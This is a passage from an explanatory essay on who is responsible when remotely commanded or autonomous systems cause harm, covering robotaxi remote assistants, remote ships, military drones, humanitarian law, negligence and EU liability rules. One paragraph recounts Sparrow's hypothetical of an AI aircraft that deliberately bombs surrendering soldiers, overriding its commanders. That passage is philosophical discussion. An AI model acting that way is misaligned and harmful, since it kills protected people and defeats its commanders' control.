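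Traffic law varies in the same way. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus while children are getting on, but Britain has no such rule, so drivers there may pass slowly and carefully. When a traffic light is out, drivers in California must treat the junction as an all-way stop, while drivers in Britain treat it as unmarked.

Siemieniuch and colleagues point out that contracts divide authority, responsibility and liability among the firms in a network. Such a contract can settle which firm pays for a mistake, but it can't make the night shift lawful in Turkey or give British police the power to arrest someone in another country. Working out which authorities can act is as difficult as working out which rules apply.

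### Driving into Britain from abroad

In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the UK government on law reform, considered the most direct form of command across a border. It defined remote driving as using a wireless link to control a vehicle on a public road from outside the vehicle. One possible use is delivering rental cars to customers.

The Law Commission (2023) called the existing law on remote driving unsatisfactory because no clear legal requirement stopped a company willing to take risks from setting up a remote driving centre, provided its vehicles weren't clearly unsafe. More careful companies might stay away because they couldn't tell what the law allowed. The Commission suggested amending regulations from 1986 to bring in a quick prohibition, with exemptions, and later creating a full licensing system under a new Act of Parliament.

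The Law Commission's *Remote driving review* recommends banning remote drivers based abroad because of the lack of enforcement powers. The ban would last until suitable international agreements were in place, according to The Independent.

Suppose someone in another country remotely steers a rental car into a cyclist in Leeds. British police can examine the car and the road, and under the proposed system regulators could withdraw the company's licence. But the police can't breathalyse the driver or seize the driver's equipment. They would have to ask the other country for help, and any alcohol would have left the driver's body long before the request arrived. Extradition is slow and generally reserved for serious offences. The other country's police could reach the driver within the hour, but they might have no offence to charge because their traffic laws were written for their own roads.

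The government has since concentrated on vehicles that drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines these as vehicles that no individual is controlling, or monitoring in order to intervene immediately, so the definition excludes remotely driven cars. In April 2026 the minister Lightwood announced regulations on permits for automated passenger services, which include robotaxis and automated buses (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). A wider consultation on licensing, sanctions and other matters had closed in March, according to the law firm DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* (2026). The Law Commission's *Remote driving* project page records only that the Commission has published its advice.

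### Robotaxi assistants in the Philippines

In 2026, American politicians discussed a less direct kind of command, the guidance that Waymo's remote assistants give its cars. The assistants answer the cars' questions and can suggest a path round an obstacle, but they don't steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines.

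*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compared seven companies and found that only Waymo used assistants overseas. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, keeps all of its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). In a letter published with Aurora's, Waymo said that its Philippine assistants must hold a Philippine driving licence and speak good English, and that they are trained in local road rules, with further training every six months. Waymo leaves collisions and other complex emergencies to a team based entirely in the United States. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped car, and Waymo's letter adds that it has never done so outside training. Waymo therefore keeps the remote power most like driving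 within reach of American law.

Markey's office objects that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road vary from place to place. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies, less strongly, within the United States, since someone who passed a driving test in Michigan hasn't been tested on Texas law.

There is little evidence that overseas assistants do worse. The longer delay on their link, 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150, matters little for a question that takes a person several seconds to answer. The best-documented mistake, the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin, was made by an agent in Michigan, according to the NTSB. Markey's office asks whether that agent held a US licence, but the agent very probably knew the rule, since Michigan also requires drivers to stop for school buses. A fair comparison would need error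 rates for both groups, and all seven companies refused even to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Enforcement is a stronger reason to keep assistants in the country. American authorities have considerable power over Waymo. The road safety regulator NHTSA can investigate the company and oversee its recalls, the NTSB can investigate crashes, and states can restrict where the cars drive. When California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, the company temporarily restricted freeway driving across the country, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). But American investigators who wanted to question an unwilling assistant in the Philippines would normally need help from the Philippine authorities, who license the assistant to drive on Philippine roads and have no obvious interest in a traffic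 offence in Austin.

Several proposals would change this. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices and said he was working on legislation (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A House bill would require everyone who assists, dispatches or remotely drives a driverless truck to be in the United States or one of its territories (Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). That would bring assistants within reach of American courts, but not necessarily closer to the traffic. An assistant in Guam would qualify, for example, although Guam is far closer to Manila than to Texas. In Washington, DC, a revised bill of November 2026 would let a city department require remote operators to hold a driver's licence (Rogers, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, 2026).

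### Ships commanded from land

A ship is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies, wherever it sails. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships, including ships with nobody on board that are operated from a control centre on land. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in 2032.

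An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Informed command requires both this power to correct the ship and the ability to foresee what it will do. The group also accepted that one master might sometimes be responsible for several ships at once, which makes foresight harder.

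Suppose a Philippine citizen in an office in Southampton is operating a Norwegian-flagged ship when it hits a fishing boat on the high seas. Norway certifies the ship and must have the collision investigated, but its inspectors can't enter the office without the owner's consent or British help. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state and the person's own country can bring charges against the master, or anyone else in the ship's service, over a collision on the high seas. If an operator on land counts as being in the ship's service, which seems likely, Norway or the Philippines could prosecute. Britain apparently could not, even though the operator, the controls and probably the recordings are in Southampton.

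The convention was written on the assumption that the people running a ship would be on it. A country can investigate a collision in its own waters and can often prosecute. A ship might pass through several countries' waters on a single voyage while its remote operator stays in one place.

### Nine forces in one division

Military commanders have long dealt with conflicting rules, even when no autonomous machines were involved. Major-General Andrew Stewart, who commanded the multinational division in south-east Iraq in 2004, described leading forces from nine nations under different rules of engagement, the instructions on when soldiers may use force. Each government sets these for its own troops according to its own law and politics. Japan's contingent, for example, could use weapons only in very limited circumstances, and Dutch troops provided security in the province where it was based.

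Different contingents could therefore respond differently to an order such as "keep this road open". One might fight to hold the road, while another might withdraw as soon as holding it required more than self-defence. A general who knew only one country's rules could badly misjudge the result. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, urged coalition forces in Iraq to adopt standard rules that allowed broader self-defence, so that quick-reaction forces would less often have to recover lost ground. A general can request such rules but needs the governments' consent to adopt them.

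Stewart had an advantage over the planner in Loughborough because his subordinates knew their own rules and could tell him when an order was impossible before anyone acted on it. Scheduling software at a Turkish plant could also flag an order that breaks Turkish law, but only if someone had entered the law as a constraint and arranged for the warning to reach the planner.

### Would local staff solve the problem?

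Local staff would help most with culture and law. An Afghan watching the Uruzgan video would not have taken dawn prayer for a sign of the Taliban. A remote driver in Leeds knows British junctions and can be found by the police. Local staff help less with the environment when the conditions are new to everyone. Someone who has lived in Houston for thirty years knows which underpasses flood, but not how a particular car's sensors respond to standing water, which has to be tested.

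Gathering local knowledge takes time and money. Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map a city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Local staff are also a continuing expense, because separate teams are less efficient than a shared one. Suppose that an average of n cars need help at any moment, and that the requests are random and independent. The number then typically varies by about √n, so a centre that wants to answer promptly needs roughly

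n + 2√n

seats. A city with an average of 4 requests at a time needs 4 + 2√4 = 8 seats, so ten such cities with separate teams need 80. A single centre serving all ten would handle 40 requests at a time, and needs only 40 + 2√40 ≈ 53. Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes about five people, so the local teams would employ about 400 people and the shared centre 265. In a city-wide power cut, the shared centre could also reassign people from the other nine cities.

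Time zones also affect how alert assistants are. When it is 11 at night in Arizona, it is 2 in the afternoon in Manila, so assistants there can cover the American night during their own day. Aurora's assistants are all in the United States and work 12-hour day and night shifts. A tired assistant who knows the local roads may foresee less than an alert one who learned about them in a classroom.

The hip-joint network already employs the local experts. The managers of the finishing plant in Turkey know the limit on night work and could tell the planner about it in a minute, but the scheduling software adds the shift without their input. The other firms could require a local manager to approve any such change. If approval took until the next morning, the planner would lose up to one of the two days the command was meant to save.

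## Who is legally responsible when the commander did not foresee the outcome?

If the planner doesn't wait for that approval and someone is harmed, whoever gave the last command is responsible under the last-command rule. The rule comes from British military doctrine, and the officials who wrote it down had doubts about it from the start.

### The British rule and its revisions

Siemieniuch and colleagues cited no document for the rule, but their wording closely matches paragraph 510 of the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a discussion paper on drones. According to that paragraph, legal responsibility for a military activity "remains with the last person to issue the command" for it.

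The paragraph then attaches two conditions: the system's basic principles of operation must already have proved lawful, and the person giving orders must keep its use lawful throughout the task. The ministry also admitted to an "implicit assumption" that the system would go on behaving predictably after the command. It called this "problematical" for complex systems that operate for long periods, and guessed that predictability was inversely proportional to the complexity of the mission and its surroundings. This is a rule of thumb, since neither predictability nor complexity has a unit of measurement.

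The ministry's answer was that whoever holds legal responsibility would have to supervise a long and complex mission throughout. An armed aircraft would therefore need a two-way data link, though perhaps not a continuous one. A complex weapon would probably also need a log of authorisations and decisions for any later legal inquiry. So the 2015 objection by Siemieniuch and colleagues, that the rule presumes foresight and a chance to correct, partly repeats one from the paragraph that was apparently their source.

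The 2011 paper is less convincing about designers. The ministry reasoned that, if the logic for manned aircraft still held, designers would have met their responsibilities once the authorities certified the system. But it conceded that certifiers check only that the aircraft is safe, for example that releasing a weapon doesn't damage it, and not how anyone uses the weapon. A separate legal review of every new weapon partly fills this gap. Still, a designer might bear no responsibility after certification, even if the target-recognition software later failed.

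The Ministry of Defence replaced the paper in 2017 with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which it amended in January 2018. Paragraph 4.19 of the amended version states that civil and criminal responsibility "may lie with" the government, the chain of command and the last person to issue the command. The earlier wording, "remains with", implied that one person holds the responsibility and that the matter is settled, while the new wording allows several people and the government to be responsible at once, depending on the facts. The ministry kept the passage on predictability almost word for word, adding that ongoing testing becomes important, but removed the decisions log and the claim about designers.

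Neither text was law, and neither is current. According to its preface, the 2011 paper doesn't describe "a position of consensus" and aims to energise debate. The campaign group Drone Wars reports in *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin* that the Ministry of Defence took the paper off its website for six months after press coverage. The 2017 publication was doctrine, but the ministry has withdrawn it too, and the download page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) lists a general publication on air power as its successor. Siemieniuch and colleagues therefore seem to have treated one sentence in a discussion paper as an established rule.

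The most relevant policy today is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which moves further from the last-command rule. Humans remain responsible for the lawful use of AI, but the behaviour of an AI-enabled system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". The people who design, train, test, approve and use the system share that responsibility. Senior staff must name a responsible person for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data, and state who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use. They must check again if the context changes.

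In this policy, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks good practice. Staff must consider emergent effects between linked systems and failures that cascade from one to another. They should, but are not required to, understand how an AI system behaves when it interacts with other systems, which the Loughborough planner did not know. They must also have measures to limit a system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function, and must take an operational system out of use if it goes outside acceptable limits.

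JSP 936 is partly an aspiration, and its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. UK Defence Journal reports in *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* that each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The policy was due for review by about November 2026. It can't change anyone's criminal liability, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful armed force would do.

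Identifying who is responsible may become harder as armed forces link more equipment together. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, describes plans to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, air and sea. An officer who approves a strike in such a network may depend on a sensor, a database and software run by three other units.

### Does humanitarian law contain the rule?

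International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in armed conflict, does not embody the last-command rule, at least in the form that Siemieniuch and colleagues attributed to it. No treaty singles out the last person to give a command, and several separate rules can apply to a single strike.

Suppose a colonel sends an armed drone to find and destroy rocket launchers in a valley over the next six hours, without further approval. In the fourth hour, the software mistakes a lorry full of drainage pipes for a launcher, and the drone kills the three civilians in it. The colonel didn't foresee this. The colonel's country has joined the two treaties that matter most here, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

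Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who orders a war crime is responsible for it. But ordering means getting another person to commit the crime, and a drone isn't a person. A prosecutor would more likely treat the drone as the colonel's weapon and charge the colonel with committing the crime directly.

Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. For an outcome such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have read as near certainty. The colonel expected the drone to hit launchers, so a charge of intentionally attacking civilians would fail. Under Article 30, lack of foresight is normally a complete defence, whereas the last-command rule would make the colonel responsible.

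Courts disagree about whether a colonel who foresaw a serious risk and took it anyway is guilty. In *Blaškić* (2004), appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that people can be guilty of ordering a crime if they knew of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit it in carrying out the order. In *Galić* (2003), trial judges at the same tribunal held that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. A colonel who knew that the software often confused lorries with launchers might therefore be guilty under that tribunal's case law but not under the Rome Statute.

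**Command responsibility.** Lawyers use this term more narrowly than its everyday meaning suggests. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three things are true:

- they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes
- they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for investigation
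- the crimes resulted from their failure to control the forces properly.

Under the "should have known" standard in Article 28, a commander can be guilty without having foreseen anything, but only if somebody else has committed a crime. The drone can't commit one because it has no intent, and its operators probably haven't committed one if they honestly believed they were attacking launchers. Article 28 would apply to the colonel if the operators had begun attacking civilian lorries on purpose and the colonel had ignored reports of it. The standard is higher for superiors outside the armed forces, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

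The court has also considered a commander's distance from his troops. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered and raped civilians. He stayed mostly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 of failing to prevent or punish these crimes, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties a remote commander faces with troops in a foreign country. Remoteness therefore seems to reduce what the law requires of a commander. That is fair when the commander cannot avoid being far away, but it is more troubling when an army chooses to keep its commanders at a distance.

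Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, fits the lorry strike best. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can mean a whole staff and not only the person who gives the final order. They have to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. Attackers also have to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

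These duties depend on the information available at the time. When the UK ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. The idea is older than the protocol. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway, had his troops lay waste to the province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet force to pursue him, but none came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, judging the situation as it had appeared to him, even though he may have been mistaken.

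A commander can't rely on ignorance alone. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges in *Galić* asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. British doctrine is looser. According to the ministry's 2011 and 2017 texts, an attack that a human authorises complies with the law if that person "believed" on the available information that it did. A sincere but careless belief would meet that wording, though probably not the test in *Galić*.

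Through Article 57, humanitarian law therefore comes close to embodying the *need for an informed command*. The article requires people to anticipate harm and to stop an attack that is going wrong, the same two abilities that Siemieniuch and colleagues wanted.

It is hard to say whether the colonel could comply by making all the decisions in advance. Once the drone is flying without supervision, nothing can "become apparent" to anyone. One argument is that the colonel must keep a link open, because otherwise the duty to suspend an attack would mean nothing. The opposing argument is that a commander can instead take precautions before launch by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target, as an artillery officer does because a shell can't be recalled. That comparison suits a two-minute flight better than a six-hour one, during which dozens of lorries may enter the valley.

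**State responsibility.** Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state that breaks the rules is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and has to pay compensation where appropriate. The families of the three people in the lorry wouldn't need anyone to identify the guilty officer. The mistake could have been the colonel's, the software team's or the testers', if they acted for the state.

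There must still be a breach. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the drone hit the lorry anyway, the state may owe nothing. Governments sometimes pay regardless. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

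The colonel's position changes with what people knew before the launch.

| What people knew | War crime by the colonel? | Breach of the duty to take precautions? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have discovered that pipes confuse the software | No | Probably not |
| Testers had discovered it but never told the colonel | No | Probably, through the failure to pass the warning on |
| The colonel had the test report but didn't read it | Unlikely | Very probably |
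| The colonel read the report and chose a road full of lorries anyway | Depends on the court | Yes |

It can be hard to find out who knew what before a strike. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. "No human involvement" presumably refers to the choice of target, because somebody launched the drone. An investigator would want to know what that person expected it to attack.

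The other case is a US strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly picked the target from out-of-date data, and the people checking it missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. If the reports are right, the last person to approve the strike may have known less than whoever should have updated the data, and an inquiry that followed the last-command rule would wrongly look no further than the approver.

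### American policy and the UN draft

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Australian Army's professional website The Cove explains. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, so the duty doesn't fall only on the last commander. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. The colonel's drone might satisfy this rule, since it hit the lorry inside the valley and within six hours.

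Most governments also want binding international rules. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus and that the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ninety-eight states supported or were open to negotiating one. The parties will decide whether the text becomes binding only after it is drafted.

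The experts already have a draft from July 2026 that addresses foresight. Paragraph 32 would prohibit the use of these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Paragraph 39(c) covers predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued that the two paragraphs together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

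Under the last-command rule, the colonel can launch the drone but is responsible for whatever happens. Paragraph 32 of the draft instead prohibits the launch if the colonel can't anticipate and limit the drone's effects. This gives commanders a reason to find out what the drone will do before launching it. Much would depend on how precisely they had to anticipate its effects. The colonel could easily anticipate that it will destroy some vehicles in the valley without knowing whether the lorry will be one of them.

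This wording may not survive. The July text was a draft, which the experts revised before adopting their report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Governments also read the text differently. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation insists that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control over a weapon.

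Many of the systems relevant to informed command would fall outside the new rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version of those rules, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that waits for an officer to approve each target probably wouldn't fit that description, even if the officer approves every one.

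### Negligence and the foreseeable kind of harm

Civilian commanders mostly face claims for compensation. In England and many other countries, the usual claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and so causing a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the commander's position would have foreseen, so the commander's failure to think about the danger is no defence.

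Two cases about one fire show how much legal responsibility can depend on the evidence. In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding and caught fire, damaging the wharf and two other ships. In 1961 the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases, rejected the wharf owner's claim because the crew couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Five years later the same court upheld the claim by the owners of the two damaged ships. On the evidence in that case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have realised that there was a small risk of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

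The wharf owner probably had a reason not to press the argument that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have foreseen a fire. If he should have, so should the people welding above the oil, and under local law at the time their own negligence could have defeated the claim. Firms in a dispute over linked systems are likely to use similar tactics, because a firm that argues its partner should have foreseen a cascade can be asked why it didn't foresee the cascade itself.

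The person at fault doesn't have to foresee exactly how the harm happens. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords decided in 1963 that he could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher who sends a driverless van through a street festival can be liable if it was foreseeable that the van might hit somebody, even if the dispatcher couldn't have foreseen which costume would confuse its cameras.

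A commander may be unable to predict what a system will do next and still foresee the kind of harm it could cause, so negligence is easier to prove than the emphasis on unpredictable machines suggests. But foreseeing a remote possibility isn't always enough for liability. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and struck a woman in the road outside her house. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, since a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk. Someone dispatching a van would probably have to take more care than the club, because a van can do more damage than a cricket ball.

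Some losses bring no compensation even when they are easy to foresee. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), a contractor's workers in Birmingham cut a power cable and shut down a nearby factory overnight while metal was in the furnace. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damage to the metal and £400 for the lost profit on that melt, but refused £1,767 for four more melts that the factory could have done with the power on. English courts generally don't award damages for purely financial loss of this kind. If a careless command to a linked system made hundreds of firms lose a day's trade, it might leave no one liable to them in negligence.

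The planner in Loughborough would very probably win if sued for negligence. A patient whose operation the Polish printing firm had delayed would have to show that the planner owed them a duty of care, and that a reasonable planner would have expected a two-day change to displace another hospital's order. The firms' confidentiality makes this hard to prove. If the planner lost, the employer would normally pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work.

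Criminal courts look more closely at what the person actually knew. In 2012 an English optometrist, Honey Rose, examined a seven-year-old boy but failed to look properly at the back of his eyes, where images showed signs of dangerous fluid on the brain. He died five months later. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017 because the jury should have considered what someone with her knowledge could have foreseen, without adding what a proper examination would have revealed.

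So a commander who never opens the safety report could be harder to convict of manslaughter than one who reads it and carries on. The court reasoned that otherwise any professional who missed a routine check might be guilty of manslaughter. Other offences, including those in health and safety law, can cover the missed check itself.

### Liability without foresight

Under strict liability, a claimant needn't show that anyone was careless. The main European law on strict liability for products is changing this month. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. A van sold in November 2026 would fall under the old directive even if it crashed in 2030.

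The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence suggested almost the opposite, that designers' responsibilities end at certification.

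The directive also helps claimants who can't find out how a complicated system works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

Foreseeability still matters to some extent. A manufacturer is normally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the manufacturer controlled the product. This is much harder to prove than that a reasonable person wouldn't have noticed the defect. A paper in an engineering journal might defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it. Countries can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

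The directive wouldn't help much in the case of the hip joints. It compensates individuals for death, injury and damage to certain property or data, but not businesses for lost orders. The joints themselves were sound. The scheduling software worked as designed, so a court might well find no defect in any of the programs, even though together they delayed an operation. The directive holds manufacturers and other suppliers liable, so it does not make a commander liable merely for using the product.

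Britain left the EU before the new directive and still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old one. Its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen the accident.

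The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules about criminal responsibility that reverse the last-command rule. A person in an authorised self-driving car who could take over but isn't driving is a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person generally can't commit an offence through the way it drives, even if they gave the last command by pressing the button. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives adequate warning.

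A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to regulators for how the car drives. Another licensed company must oversee journeys in which nobody on board could take over. It is a crime for either company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Parliament therefore put responsibility on the people most likely to know how the car behaves. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how well it works.

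Aviation has had strict liability for much longer. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft generally has to pay for damage it causes to people or property on the ground, even without proof of negligence. This is because people on the ground can do nothing to avoid a falling aircraft and would struggle to find out what went wrong in the cockpit. The Law Commission, which published a report on autonomy in aviation in 2026, therefore started from a law that already compensates some victims whether or not the pilot foresaw the damage. Criminal responsibility is harder to settle this way, because a fair prosecution usually needs a person who did something wrong.

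The EU's AI Act instead sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, to help the commander oversee the system. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and intervene or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying electricity, so the rule could cover a grid operator's control room. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

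These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the grid, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that other safety laws cover. Someone harmed in the meantime may still have a claim under product liability or national negligence law. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the delay could matter for decades if a control room keeps using the same software.

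## Is it fair to blame a commander for an outcome they could not foresee?

Under strict liability, an aircraft's owner pays for damage on the ground even if the pilot did nothing wrong. Few people find this unfair, because paying doesn't imply that the owner behaved badly. Blaming a commander for a death is harsher, because it implies that the commander acted wrongly and deserves anger or punishment.

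Philosophers have usually set two conditions on blame, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have known, or been able to know, roughly what they were doing, and must have had some control over it. The last-command rule includes neither condition, so it can pick out someone who knew little and had even less control. When nobody meets the conditions but it still seems that someone should answer for the harm, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

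The colonel whose drone mistook a lorry full of drainage pipes for a rocket launcher and killed three civilians is a good test case if we add a few invented details. The colonel has read in the test report that the software mistakes an ordinary lorry for a launcher about once in 500 times. The report doesn't mention pipes because the testers never tried them. About 50 lorries use the valley road during the six hours the drone is there.

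### The view that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when learning machines cause harm, we sometimes can't fairly hold anyone responsible. He began with ordinary machines, whose users learn from an operating manual what the machine will do and so take over control of it from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. We hold the user responsible if it sets fire to the house in the normal way, but the manufacturer if it explodes.

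No manual can fully describe what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay wasn't a simple programming mistake either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

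Matthias also considered a NASA technician remotely driving a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thought that we wouldn't hold the technician responsible and that society would bear the loss. That seems right if the technician had no safer way to drive. But if the technician could have parked until the storm passed and instead drove on at full speed, we would blame them for that decision, even though the signal was delayed and they didn't know about the hole.

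Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons by a different argument. He imagined an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers and the commanding officer didn't choose this, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, reports his conclusion that such weapons are unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

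Sparrow's argument applies only to machines with aims of their own, and the colonel's drone had none. It was carrying out the colonel's order when it misidentified a lorry. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that his argument doesn't apply to the remote and semi-autonomous military robots of the time. Matthias's argument applies more widely because it requires only that nobody can predict what the machine will do. By his reasoning, the colonel couldn't have known about the pipes and so isn't to blame.

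This seems too generous, because the colonel did know that the software made mistakes. If each mistake is independent, the chance that the drone would attack at least one of the 50 innocent lorries was

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one in ten. The colonel couldn't foresee which lorry the drone would hit, or why, but could easily foresee that it might hit one. Matthias makes a similar concession in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

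### Blame for an earlier choice

Philosophers use "tracing" to mean blaming someone because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to see a pedestrian in time, but chose to drink before driving.

Holly Smith applied this idea to ignorance in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know the danger because they failed to read a recent medical journal. Smith called such a failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant. She separated the question of whether the doctor is to blame for not reading the journal from the question of whether the doctor is also to blame for the baby's injury. Devitt (2023), in a chapter about soldiers who work with AI, similarly holds that an uninformed person isn't blameworthy unless their own actions kept them from learning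 what they needed to know.

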